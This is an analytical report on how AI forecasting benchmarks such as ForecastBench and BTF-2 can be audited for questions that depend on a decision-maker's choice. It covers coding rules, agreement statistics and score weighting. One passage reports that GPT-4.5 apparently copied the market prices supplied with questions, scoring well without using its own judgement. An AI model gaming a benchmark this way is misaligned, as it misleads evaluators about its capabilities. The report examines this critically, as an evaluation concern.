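It was also one of the easiest questions in the set. With 23 days left and no Ukrainian army near the peninsula, a forecaster could answer "almost certainly not" without considering either government's aims. The grades record what an answer depends on, and an answer can depend on strategy even when the question doesn't test strategic skill. The coder should therefore note the crowd's forecast next to the grade wherever the pool supplies one, since an auditor can learn little about strategic skill from a grade 4 question that the crowd puts at 1%.

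### Cases that need a rule

Coders can count a vote as one decision if the voters can bargain with one another over the result before they vote, and as many decisions if they can't. Under this rule, a parliament or a rate-setting committee is a single decider, while a question about an electorate is grade 1. One of FutureSearch's example questions is whether a television comedy will receive four Golden Globe nominations. This is also grade 1, because the voters fill in separate ballots.

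Questions about coups are harder to code. The Metaculus set includes a question on whether there will be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America before a deadline in July. No coder can name the plotters in advance, but one group acting alone could make the answer Yes, so the question isn't about the sum of many people's choices. Plotters also have to guess whether the rest of the army will join them or resist. Grade 4 fits the reasoning such a question requires, though it depends on a loose reading of "identifiable". The coder can flag cases like this so that the auditor can report the share with and without them.

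Trivial choices can also inflate the count. Karkar and Chopra began with about 10,000 market questions and discarded most of them, including one about whether a particular user would be active on the Manifold platform again before April. By the three tests, that is a grade 3 question, a discretionary choice by an identifiable person, but it doesn't measure anyone's grasp of politics or business. In a pool that draws on Manifold, coders should mark questions about private matters separately.

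Coders should never see how a question resolved. If Harvard had lost its status in June, the government's determination would look obvious afterwards, and a coder might give the question a lower grade than was justified on the day of the forecast.

### Measuring agreement between two coders

A single coder may apply the rules in a way that nobody else would. The usual check is to have two people code the same questions separately and then measure how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Bean and colleagues reported for their benchmark review, does this:

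κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each coder assigned codes at random but kept their own overall proportions.

Suppose two coders sort 100 questions into choice questions (grades 2 to 4) and the rest, with these invented results:

| | B: choice | B: not a choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: choice** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **A: not a choice** | 8 | 62 | 70 |
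| **Total** | 32 | 68 | 100 |

They agree on 86 questions, so *p*ₒ is 0.86. By chance, both would say "choice" 0.30 × 0.32 of the time and "not a choice" 0.70 × 0.68 of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.572. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.572)/(1 − 0.572), or 0.67.

The coders' totals are almost the same, 30% and 32%, even though the coders disagree about 14 questions. Those totals may be enough for an auditor who wants only the overall share. But the disagreement is a problem for anyone comparing a model's scores on choice questions with its scores on the rest, because 14 questions would change groups depending on who coded them.

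Raw agreement is misleading when the pool has few choice questions. If two coders each mark three questions in a hundred as choice questions, but only one question is marked by both, they still agree on 96. Kappa is only 0.31, which shows that they can't reliably recognise choice questions.

For the full five grades, weighted kappa is more suitable, because confusing grades 3 and 4 is a smaller mistake than confusing 0 and 4. It squares the difference between the two coders' grades on each question, adds up the squares, divides that sum by the sum expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. A difference of four grades therefore counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

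The coders should try the rules on about 20 questions, discuss where they differ, revise the rules and then code new questions. The published kappa should come from the new questions, before any discussion. A third person can then settle the disagreements. If most disagreements are between grades 1 and 2, the rules about bodies and open decisions probably need more work.

### Using a language model as a coder

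Two people can code a hundred questions in a day or two. For a pool of thousands, an auditor will want a language model to code most of them.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, shows how this is often done. He had two models, Claude and GPT-4o, sort 568 Metaculus questions by topic. They agreed on 499 of them, or 87.9%, with a kappa of 0.836, and he used Claude's label where they differed. (Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 26%.)

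That is high agreement, but no person coded any of the questions, so it doesn't show that the labels were right. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Spiro's main finding suggests this, since the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how alike the models are, because all the errors are measured against the same outcomes, and even two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation is still a good reason to check a model's codes against people's. A question's topic is also easier to code than its grade. A model can recognise a geopolitics question by its vocabulary, but it can't use the vocabulary to work out whether a decision had already been announced.

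To check the model, two people code a random sample of the pool, settle their disagreements, and compare their codes with the model's. Two numbers describe the model's errors: sensitivity, the share of true choice questions that it labels as such, and specificity, the share of other questions that it correctly leaves out.

With these two numbers the auditor can correct the model's total. If *p* is the true share of choice questions, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the model will report an apparent share *q* made up of true finds and false alarms:

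*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a model labels 30% of a pool as choice questions, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The true share is then (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.20/0.75, which is about 27%. About 7 of the 30 percentage points are false alarms, and the model missed choice questions that make up another 4% of the pool.

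The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With 113 questions, the size of the Metaculus set, the sampling error on the apparent 30% is about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/113)). The correction divides by 0.75, which widens this to about 11 points, so the corrected share lies between 16% and 38%. The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and if they came from 100 hand-coded questions, 30 of them choice questions, the margin grows to about 14 points.

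Sampling error matters only if an auditor treats the 113 questions as a sample of a larger set, such as all the questions Metaculus might ask in a season. An auditor who wants only the share among those 113 would do better to code them all by hand.

A pool with few choice questions needs a model with much higher specificity. At a specificity of 0.90, a pool with no choice questions would appear to have 10%. A pool with a true share of 5% would appear to have about 14%, and more than two-thirds of the questions labelled as choices would be mislabelled. Having people recheck every question the model labels as a choice, along with a random sample of the rest, would correct for this. The error rates should also be measured separately for each pool, since a model that is accurate on Metaculus's carefully worded questions may be less accurate on an exchange's contract titles.

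### How common choice questions are

No published audit appears to have coded a pool of forecasting questions by who decides the answer. The existing work sorts questions by topic. Karkar and Chopra, for instance, had a language model assign market questions to six topics with five subtopics each. They balanced the topics to compare models' performance on each, so the topic shares in their final set of 392 questions don't show how common each topic normally is on the markets.

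The true share of choice questions is therefore unknown for every major pool. Topic tables can give rough limits if the assumptions allow for wide ranges and are stated openly.

A language model labelled 35 of the 113 questions in the Metaculus set as domestic politics and 29 as geopolitics, which together make up 57%. Some of these will be about elections or other outcomes that no single actor decides. But many questions on other topics also depend on someone's choice. Murphy gives one example question for each of the other eight topics, and at least seven of them depend on a decision by an identifiable body. The health example depends on whether the American disease-control agency raises its travel warning for Colombia, and the example under "other" depends on whether the website WorldAtlas relabels the Gulf of Mexico. Murphy chose these examples as illustrations, so they can't be used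 to estimate the share of questions that depend on a choice, but they suggest that 57% could be too low.

ForecastBench is nearly the reverse. Of the 66 geopolitics questions in Murphy's sample, 40 are probably the conflict counts, which are grade 1, and the other 26 or so come from the market half. The dataset half contains hardly any choice questions, so choice questions can't make up much more than half of the sample even if every market question is one. Their share is probably well below that, because Polymarket supplied 126 of the 200 market questions and Manifold 44, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which concentrate on public affairs, supplied only 30 between them.

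The table turns these topic counts into ranges. The fractions are guesses, set far apart on purpose, and the ranges are not confidence intervals.

| Pool | Low assumption | High assumption | Share of choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus set, 113 questions | Half of the 64 on politics and geopolitics, a fifth of the rest | Nine-tenths of the 64, four-fifths of the rest | 37–86% |
| Bosse and colleagues' set, the basis of BTF-2 | Half of the 72% on governments, courts and diplomacy, a tenth of the rest | Nine-tenths of the 72%, half of the rest | 39–79% |
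| ForecastBench sample, 400 questions | Half of the 26 on geopolitics, a tenth of the other 174 market questions | Nine-tenths of the 26, half of the 174 | 8–28% |
| Prophet Arena, 1,367 events | A quarter of the 7% on politics, none of the rest | Nine-tenths of politics, half of "other", a twentieth of sport and entertainment | 2–15% |

The low assumption for Prophet Arena is harsher than the others because exchanges often list elections and approval ratings under politics, and both are grade 1.

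Even with such loose assumptions, the top two ranges don't overlap with the bottom two. The share of choice questions is probably several times higher in the top two pools than in the bottom two, so neither "rarely" nor "usually" describes how often forecasting benchmarks include them.

The ranges can't separate open decisions from routine ones, which is the more important distinction for strategic skill. FutureSearch says that BTF-2's questions require "modeling institutional behavior" and that very few can be answered by extrapolating a trend. If so, most of its choice questions should be grade 3 or 4. But FutureSearch is describing its own product, and a question set with many regulators and courts could also include many routine decisions.

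BTF-2 is a good dataset for this coding because FutureSearch has published all of it. Each question comes with its background and full resolution criteria, which a coder needs to separate grade 2 from grade 3. Each also has a written explanation of how it resolved. The auditor would hide these explanations during the coding, then use them to check whether the actor the coders named was the one who decided the outcome. Two people coding a random 200 of the 1,417 questions could estimate the share of choice questions to within about seven percentage points either way, whereas the topic labels only narrow it to a 40-point range.

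## Working out how much of the score rests on choices

An auditor can't work out how much choice questions matter to a benchmark's final score just by counting them, because organisers often give some questions more weight than others. A system can also be bad at predicting choices with so little effect on its score that nobody notices.

### From a share of questions to a share of the score

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scores ForecastBench's market and dataset questions separately, then gives the two results equal weight. If 30% of the market questions are choice questions and none of the dataset questions are, choice questions carry 15% of the total weight (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0%).

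Pooling all the resolved questions gives the wrong answer, because each market question weighs about nine times as much as each dataset question. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters. If 17 of the 57 market questions were choice questions, they would make up 3% of the combined 578 questions but 15% of the score.

The 30% is an assumption. The topic counts in Murphy's sample are compatible with anything from about 15% to 55% of the market half.

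The calculation is different for other benchmarks. BTF-2's score is a plain average over its questions, so the share of its questions that are about choices is also their share of the score. FutureX's easiest level counts for 10% of the score, so if all its choice questions fell in that level, they could make up at most 10% of the score, however many there were.

Choice questions carry almost no weight on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ranks new systems there once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission, and leaves out market questions. FRI described this rule in July 2026, and Dominus found that it still applied in August. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that board, but their rank is not evidence that they can predict what a government or a union will do.

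### How the Brier Index turns errors into points

FRI made the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), ForecastBench's main measure in March 2026. The best AI systems at the time had a Brier score of 0.103, or an index of 67.9. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain how to read such figures in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A forecaster who gave 67.9% to everything that happened and 32.1% to everything that didn't would get the same score. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right, since someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side every time but score only 51.

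Because of the square root, the same increase in Brier score lowers the index more when the starting score is good. Adding 0.01 to a Brier score of 0.040 lowers the index by 2.4 points, while adding it to 0.148 lowers it by 1.3. The overall figure therefore depends on whether organisers average the dataset and market scores before or after converting them. In April 2026 the superforecasters had 63.9 on dataset questions, 80.3 on market questions and 70.9 overall. Averaging the two indices would give 72.1, but averaging the Brier scores and then converting gives 70.9, so FRI apparently averages first. Murphy averages the indices, which makes his overall figures slightly higher than the leaderboard's would be.

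Kučinskas and colleagues originally claimed that forecasters always maximise their expected index by reporting what they believe. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends on the absolute error, which rewards rounding a forecast to 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and explained that it doesn't affect the rankings. Murphy notes that the problem shrinks as the number of questions grows. An auditor with few questions about choices should compare Brier scores on them rather than index scores.

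### What a weakness on choice questions costs

Suppose one system has a Brier score of 0.148 on dataset questions and 0.040 on market questions. A second system matches it except on choice questions, where its Brier score is 0.05 worse. This is a serious weakness, because if the first system got the odds on those questions exactly right, the second would have to be about 22 percentage points off on every one of them (0.22² is roughly 0.05).

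If 30% of market questions are choice questions, the second system's market score worsens by 0.30 × 0.05, from 0.040 to 0.055. The average of its two halves rises from 0.094 to 0.1015, and its overall index falls from 69.3 to 68.1. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Choice questions in the market half | Market Brier score | Market index | Overall loss, averaging Brier scores | Overall loss, averaging indices |
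|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0400 | 80.0 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.0425 | 79.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 15% | 0.0475 | 78.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.0550 | 76.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 55% | 0.0675 | 74.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Murphy reproduces the top of the April 2026 leaderboard, where the overall 95% confidence intervals extended about 1.7 to 2 points either side for AI entries with 100 resolved market questions and about 0.7 to 1 point for those with 200 or more. A loss of 1.2 points would therefore fall inside the interval of a recent entry with 100 questions and just outside that of an established one with 200 or more. At a 5% share, the loss of 0.2 points would be too small to detect in either case.

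Even if the loss were visible, readers of the leaderboard could not tell what caused it. They see a score of 68.1, with no sign that it would have been 69.3 without the weakness on choices. A system without that weakness would get exactly the same total if its temperature forecasts were slightly worse, enough to move its dataset score from 0.148 to 0.163.

Looking at the market score alone helps a little, because in the 30% case the market index falls by 3.5 points instead of 1.2. Its intervals are also wider, though, at roughly 1.6 to 2.6 points either side for the established entries and more than 4 for the recent ones. Epoch AI republishes the leaderboard with the overall score as the default, but lets readers switch to either half.

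The same weakness would be much easier to spot in BTF-2, where choice questions may make up 39–79% of the pool. There, the weakness would add 0.02–0.04 to a mean Brier score of about 0.13. The two systems that Liptay and colleagues compared differed by only about 0.01.

### A baseline with no language model

Murphy compared the forecasting systems with a baseline that uses no language model. For each market question, the baseline submits the price that ForecastBench supplies. For each dataset question, it submits the historical base rate for that type of question, such as 0% for a tenfold rise in conflict, 99% for a swimmer keeping a world record and 58% for a share price going up.

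| System | Market index | Dataset index | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd prices and base rates | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Cassi AI's system | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Murphy's best system | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Murphy's system was the only one of the four he tested to beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. About two-thirds of its lead came from the dataset half, which contains hardly any choice questions. On the market half it led by 2.3 points, all from one of the two forecast dates, and that lead could be due to chance. But with 200 market questions, the test could easily have missed a real advantage of that size.

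The baseline uses no news, and its only information about anyone's aims is what the crowd has already put into the price. A forecaster could therefore score about 70 overall on these questions without any strategic skill.

### Whose judgement a copied price contains

For each market question, FRI gives systems on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before forecasts were due. FRI concluded that GPT-4.5 was copying these prices, and that this "reveals little about underlying capabilities". The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, which isn't proof of copying by itself because two good forecasters will often agree. But FRI also found in 2025 that the model had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

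Suppose a government threatens to expel an ambassador, and traders put the chance at 20%. Some of them had to judge whether the government was bluffing and what it would lose by backing down. A system that copies the market price gets the same score as they do, but it would do the same on a question about rainfall. The second system in the worked example could remove its whole weakness by copying prices, improving its score on choice questions by up to 0.05 without understanding anyone's aims any better.

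FRI runs its own test models on identical questions with and without the market price, which shows how much seeing the price raises their scores. Dominus calculated that their median index on market questions was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models had no search tools, so their ignorance of recent news must account for part of the 51.5. Even so, most of their margin over a constant 50% forecast came from the market price.

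It is fair for a system to use a market price. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Someone who only wants an accurate probability should welcome a system that consults the market, but it is a problem to treat the resulting score as evidence of the system's own judgement.

For that purpose, the useful quantity is how much information a forecast adds to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, estimates this by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, adding a leading model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%.

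The contrast is striking, but the human figure comes from one round and 23 people, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. The researchers also build forecasting systems. Outside entries that could do research got slightly better results, though the researchers consider this finding fragile. Neither they nor Dominus separated questions about choices from the rest, so models might add more or less on those questions than on average.

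The Federal Reserve's rate decisions show that understanding a decision-maker better can improve a forecaster's score only slightly. Good Judgment reports that before the September 2025 meeting, the market put the chance of a cut in the low 90s, while its superforecasters held at 100%. The committee cut rates, so the superforecasters' squared error was 0, compared with 0.08², or 0.0064, for a forecast of 92%. If the committee had not cut, the superforecasters' squared error would have been 1.

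### Questions vary far more than systems do

Murphy also measured how much of the variation in scores came from the questions and how much from the systems, by running 12 configurations of forecasting system five times each on the 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation and differences between systems for 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% combines chance differences between runs with any tendency of particular systems to do well or badly on particular questions. Systems would probably have accounted for a larger share if they had been more varied.

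If one system is unusually bad at choice questions, that weakness is somewhere in the 35.1%, mixed up with luck, but a weakness shared by all 12 is in the 62.2%, where it looks the same as the questions being hard. A poor score on choice questions is therefore not enough for an auditor to diagnose a weakness. The auditor has to compare the system with another forecaster on the same questions, such as the market price, so that each question's difficulty affects both.

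The margin of error on such a comparison is about 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of choice questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences in squared error. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters against the market implies an *s* of about 0.065. A system whose forecasts differ more from the market price will have a larger *s*, so suppose it is 0.13. If 30 of an entry's 100 resolved market questions are choice questions, the margin is 0.047, and a weakness of 0.05 is only just detectable. With five choice questions, the margin is 0.11, and the auditor would miss the same weakness. Several questions about the same crisis would make the true margins wider.

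Many choice questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On such a question, a forecaster who says 10% when the true chance is 3% loses only 0.005 on average, even if the mistake comes from completely misreading the actor. If choice questions follow the same pattern, only half of their 15% weight rests on decisions still in doubt, and an auditor should report that 7.5% as well.

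### Good Judgment's objections and FRI's reasons

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting and ends its April 2026 critique of ForecastBench by promoting its subscription service, but several of its objections are sound.

It calls some market questions "dataset questions in market clothing", such as those on the number of casualties in a war and whether Lionel Messi will outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. These would get grade 0 or 1 on the coding scale, so the market half is indeed a poor stand-in for questions about decisions. It also objects to citing the preliminary leaderboard, which it compares to marking only the multiple-choice part of an exam. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still did by mid-April. This objection doesn't apply to FRI's July claim of parity, which rests on the main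 leaderboard.

Good Judgment's figures for the human lead are out of date. In April the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but by August Cassi AI's newer system led them by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed. FRI adjusts each score for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error on each question and adding back the average of that error across the whole pool. As harder questions resolved, that average rose, which lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points. Index figures from different dates are therefore not comparable.

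FRI agrees with much of this. In its July announcement, it said market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events, while models may have an advantage in looking up data and working out base rates.

Karger and colleagues wanted a benchmark that a program could update every night, so they used templates. They favoured markets with active trading because their questions tend to be better written. They drew equal numbers of questions from each source and spread them across topics so that developers couldn't tune a system to one type of question.

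One of their rules, however, makes strategic skill harder to measure. When a system skipped a market question, the original design gave it the crowd's forecast, so that nobody could gain an advantage by collecting prices from the markets' websites. A system could therefore get a good score on a question about a decision it had never tried to forecast.

To deal with copying, FRI has kept a separate Baseline leaderboard for models without prices or tools, but it told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard. Alongside the new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, FRI plans updated dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. These changes address the ageing human comparison, the familiar templates and the yes-or-no format, but they don't guarantee that more of the score will depend on anyone's decisions. FRI does publish the individual forecasts, so an auditor who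 has coded the market questions can already calculate directly how each system scores on the ones that depend on decisions.

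## Testing whether models fail differently on questions about choices

A shortage of choice questions is a problem only if adding more would change what people conclude about the models. Models might rank in a different order on choice questions, so that the benchmark's top model isn't the best at strategy. Or every model might do worse on choice questions than on other questions of equal difficulty, so that the ranking is right but the scores overstate how good the models are at strategy.

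The hard part is matching the questions for difficulty. An auditor needs a reference forecaster and two sets of questions on which it does equally well, so that unpredictable decisions don't count against the models. The Brier scores in this example are invented.

| Forecaster | Choice questions | Other questions of equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Model A | 0.150 | 0.130 |
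| Model B | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The share of questions about choices determines which model wins. Model A beats model B when 10% of the pool is choice questions, with a score of 0.132 to B's 0.140 (lower is better), but loses when 90% is, with 0.148 to B's 0.140.

Suppose B had instead scored 0.160 on choice questions and 0.140 on the others. A would lead by 0.010 on both, so any pool of questions would rank the two models correctly. But a pool without choice questions would not show how far both models fall behind the reference on them.

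Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models fail differently on questions about choices. The closest study, BTF-2, asked experts to look for strategic mistakes in an agent's worst forecasts.

### The BTF-2 study

Liptay and colleagues ran four agents on BTF-2's 1,417 pastcasting questions. All four had the same short prompt and tools for searching and reading the frozen archive. A typical agent made 10 to 20 tool calls and finished in five or six minutes. The researchers compared the agents with their own stronger system.

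| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system | 1,367 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 1,417 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 1,417 | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 1,417 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta agent | 1,300 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The last two columns show calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and refinement, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score is roughly *b*(1 − *b*) plus the calibration error minus the refinement, where *b* is the share of questions that resolved Yes. FutureSearch reports that this share is 27.3% in BTF-2, so a forecaster who said 27.3% every time would score 0.198. Of the four agents, Grok had the lowest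 calibration error and the lowest refinement.

On the 1,367 questions that both answered, the stronger system beat the Opus agent by 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017). Part of this lead had nothing to do with understanding anyone's aims. About a third came from better calibration, and a plain average of four agent runs scored 0.125, achieving nearly half of the improvement. Liptay and colleagues list several ways to improve accuracy, including averaging runs, correcting past miscalibration and supplying forecasts on related questions.

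They also had a language model rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent each was in each rationale. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong ranked among the top three in 38% of the stronger system's rationales and 10% of the Opus agent's. Attention to powerful people ranked that high in 43% and 34%. The two systems therefore differed more in general caution than in attention to powerful people. Some of the difference in caution may be due to format, because the stronger system's rationales followed a set structure.

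For the expert review, the researchers picked the Opus agent's least accurate 5% of forecasts and the 5% on which it did worst relative to the stronger system, 130 questions in all. They ran the agent a second time and kept only the errors it repeated. Human forecasters with strong records then read the agent's work. They judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24.

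Some of those errors had little to do with other people's intentions. The agent would show that an extreme outcome was unlikely, then lower its probability for a milder one that would also have counted as Yes. It would extrapolate from a historical rate after the process behind it had changed, or reach a good forecast and then replace it with a more cautious one. The other errors concerned foresight about people. In most of these, the agent misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they had said, or missed what they stood to gain. The abstract of the paper's April 2026 version adds a third weakness, modelling institutional processes. The published results don't include a count of the 24 errors by kind.

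### A threatened strike and a stalled bill

The published example of misjudging whether people will follow through is a question about a Nigerian lecturers' strike. The Opus agent put the probability of a strike at 72% on its first run and 75% on its second. The stronger system put it at 30%, and no qualifying strike took place.

The agent relied on the union's announced sequence of an ultimatum, a two-week warning strike and then an indefinite one. Its main evidence was a warning from the union's leader, Chris Piwuna, that the next stage would be "total", with "no going back". At the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the two weeks to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. The agent had read a report of this and noted that the union would meet again, but in its final reasoning it treated the decision as made. Liptay and colleagues call this mistaking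 a bargaining position for a commitment.

The two forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from the four weeks that Nigeria's main labour federation had given the government to meet the lecturers' demands. The Opus agent counted the deadline as pressure towards a strike, while the stronger system concluded that it let the lecturers' union wait without appearing to back down. The stronger system also factored in the universities' Christmas closure, which the Opus agent never mentioned. In November the union denied rumours of an indefinite strike, and the December agreement gave its members a 40% pay rise.

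The case is less clear-cut than the researchers suggest. Piwuna's words left more doubt about when a strike would begin than about whether it would, and the question's deadline was the end of December.

In the second case, the agent missed an incentive. The question was whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would approve a bill on the circular economy (recycling and reusing materials) before the end of 2025. The Opus agent put the probability at 30% and then 35%, while the stronger system put it at 70%. The chamber passed the bill on 29 October.

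The bill had been on the agenda repeatedly in 2025, and each session had ended without a vote. Requests to separate it from an older bill were still pending, and industry groups had called the combined text a "legislative monster". The agent predicted further delay, and its reasoning did not address why the government might want the bill now. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which opened 12 days after the vote, and an environmental group in Congress had listed the bill among the laws to pass before then. The stronger system described the summit as "an exceptionally strong political catalyst".

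On its first run the agent failed to do the right research, making 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the summit or the climate. On its second run it found the summit but gave it little weight, which was a failure of judgement. The agent also gave more weight to industry complaints from 11 September than to a 24 September agreement that was meant to settle them, even though it had read about the agreement.

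### How much the review can show

These are convincing examples of mistakes about choices. They don't show that choices are what the agent is worst at.

Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that BTF-2 leans towards geopolitics and policy, and that this may partly explain why misjudged incentives stood out. If 60% of a pool's questions depend on someone's decision, about 60% of an agent's mistakes will involve decisions even if it answers those questions as well as the rest. The experts' error categories strengthen the pattern, because an agent can misjudge incentives only when a question involves someone's decision. Mistakes about storms or case numbers would have had to go under other headings, such as a misused historical rate.

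The researchers compared the Opus agent with the stronger system to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see a forecast as foolish because it turned out wrong. This helps, because the stronger system made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes. But the researchers still used the outcomes to select questions, keeping only those on which the two disagreed and the stronger system came closer. Suppose the true chance of a strike was 51%. Forecasts of 72% and 30% would have been equally far off, and the union's decision alone would have determined which looked like a failure of judgement. If experts had also read the agent's forecasts on questions where it came closer, without knowing the outcomes, they might have found similar flaws.

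An agent can also predict the right outcome for a bad reason, and the review would have missed that error. Chi and colleagues give some idea of how often this might happen. Once the outcome of each WorldReasoner question was known, they recorded the events that had led to it and checked how many of the five most important an agent had identified beforehand. Agents with search tools identified 10.8% of these events when their answers were right and 8.0% when they were wrong. The test is strict, since the date had to match to within a week, and human checkers accepted only 68% of the events they reviewed in the records. Even so, being right was only loosely connected with having identified the important events.

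The errors also had a limited effect on the score. In the two published cases, the Opus agent's squared error was about 0.41 higher than the stronger system's. If all 24 errors added that much, removing them would improve the agent's Brier score by 24 × 0.41/1,417, or about 0.007. That is large compared with the stronger system's 0.011 lead, but the two published errors probably had larger effects than most.

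Finally, the experts read only the Opus agent's work, so their review can't show whether the four agents would rank differently on questions about choices. The review also included no matched set of other questions for comparison.

### Higher accuracy on geopolitics than on finance

Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories, with no search tools. The models did well on geopolitics, where one might expect them to do badly if they were especially bad at predicting decisions.

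| Model | Geopolitics: correct | Finance: correct | Geopolitics: Brier score | Finance: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 44% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 48% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 56% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

For most of the models, the gap in accuracy is too large to be chance, even with 25 questions per category. But it may reflect how predictable the questions were. Many geopolitical questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and it usually doesn't, while the odds that an index will close above a certain level are often about 50/50. Karkar and Chopra don't report how many questions in each category resolved No. If 21 or 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions did, always answering No would have matched every model's accuracy in that category.

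GPT-4.1's results on geopolitics also contradict each other. It gave the most correct answers (88%) but had the worst Brier score. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so its overall score could not have been worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1, or 0.34. The likely cause is the answer format. The prompt asked for Yes or No and then a confidence between 0 and 1, but the Brier formula uses that number as the probability of Yes. A model that answered No with 85% confidence would be scored as if it had given an 85% chance of Yes. This may have affected any of the models, so the Brier scores are a poor check on the accuracy figures.

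In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the Nigerian case, a model mistook talk of a decision for the decision itself. It was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it correctly answered No, citing precedent and obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it switched to Yes.

News articles lowered the models' average accuracy on geopolitics from 85% to 80% but raised it on finance from 47% to 59%. This would fit a weakness in judging public statements. But the averages come from the same 25 questions per category, so a single answer moves a model's accuracy by four points.

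The results therefore count against the claim that models are bad at anything political. They offer little support for a single general ability, because scores could differ between categories whether models have one ability or several. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the same models lead in every category, and four models with 25 questions each are far too few for that.

### Forecasting in a simulated world

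A strategy game avoids some of these problems because researchers can record everything that happens in it. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations trade, form alliances and go to war. The game's own program controlled 3 to 10 civilisations in each of 475 worlds.

A model reads reports on a world's recent history, then does three kinds of task. It forecasts quantities and events, such as how large a treasury will be or whether one civilisation will capture another's city. It infers hidden settings, such as which civilisations are more aggressive. It also predicts what would happen if the researchers changed something. The researchers check these predictions by rerunning the game from a saved point with and without the change. A composite index gives the three kinds of task equal weight.

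This index correlated with results on real forecasting benchmarks. The third column shows how well a general capability index from the company Artificial Analysis predicted the same results.

| Real-world benchmark | Correlation with the game index | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, main leaderboard | 0.86–0.88 (4 models) | 0.99 (4 models) |
| ForecastBench, preliminary leaderboard | 0.93 (5 models) | 0.96 (4 models) |
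| Metaculus FutureEval | 0.95 (5 models) | 0.99 (5 models) |
| Prophet Arena | 0.79 (6 models) | −0.65 (3 models) |

A score from a world full of rival actors correlates with scores on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions and so has almost nothing to do with anyone's decisions. At first sight, this correlation is good evidence for one general ability.

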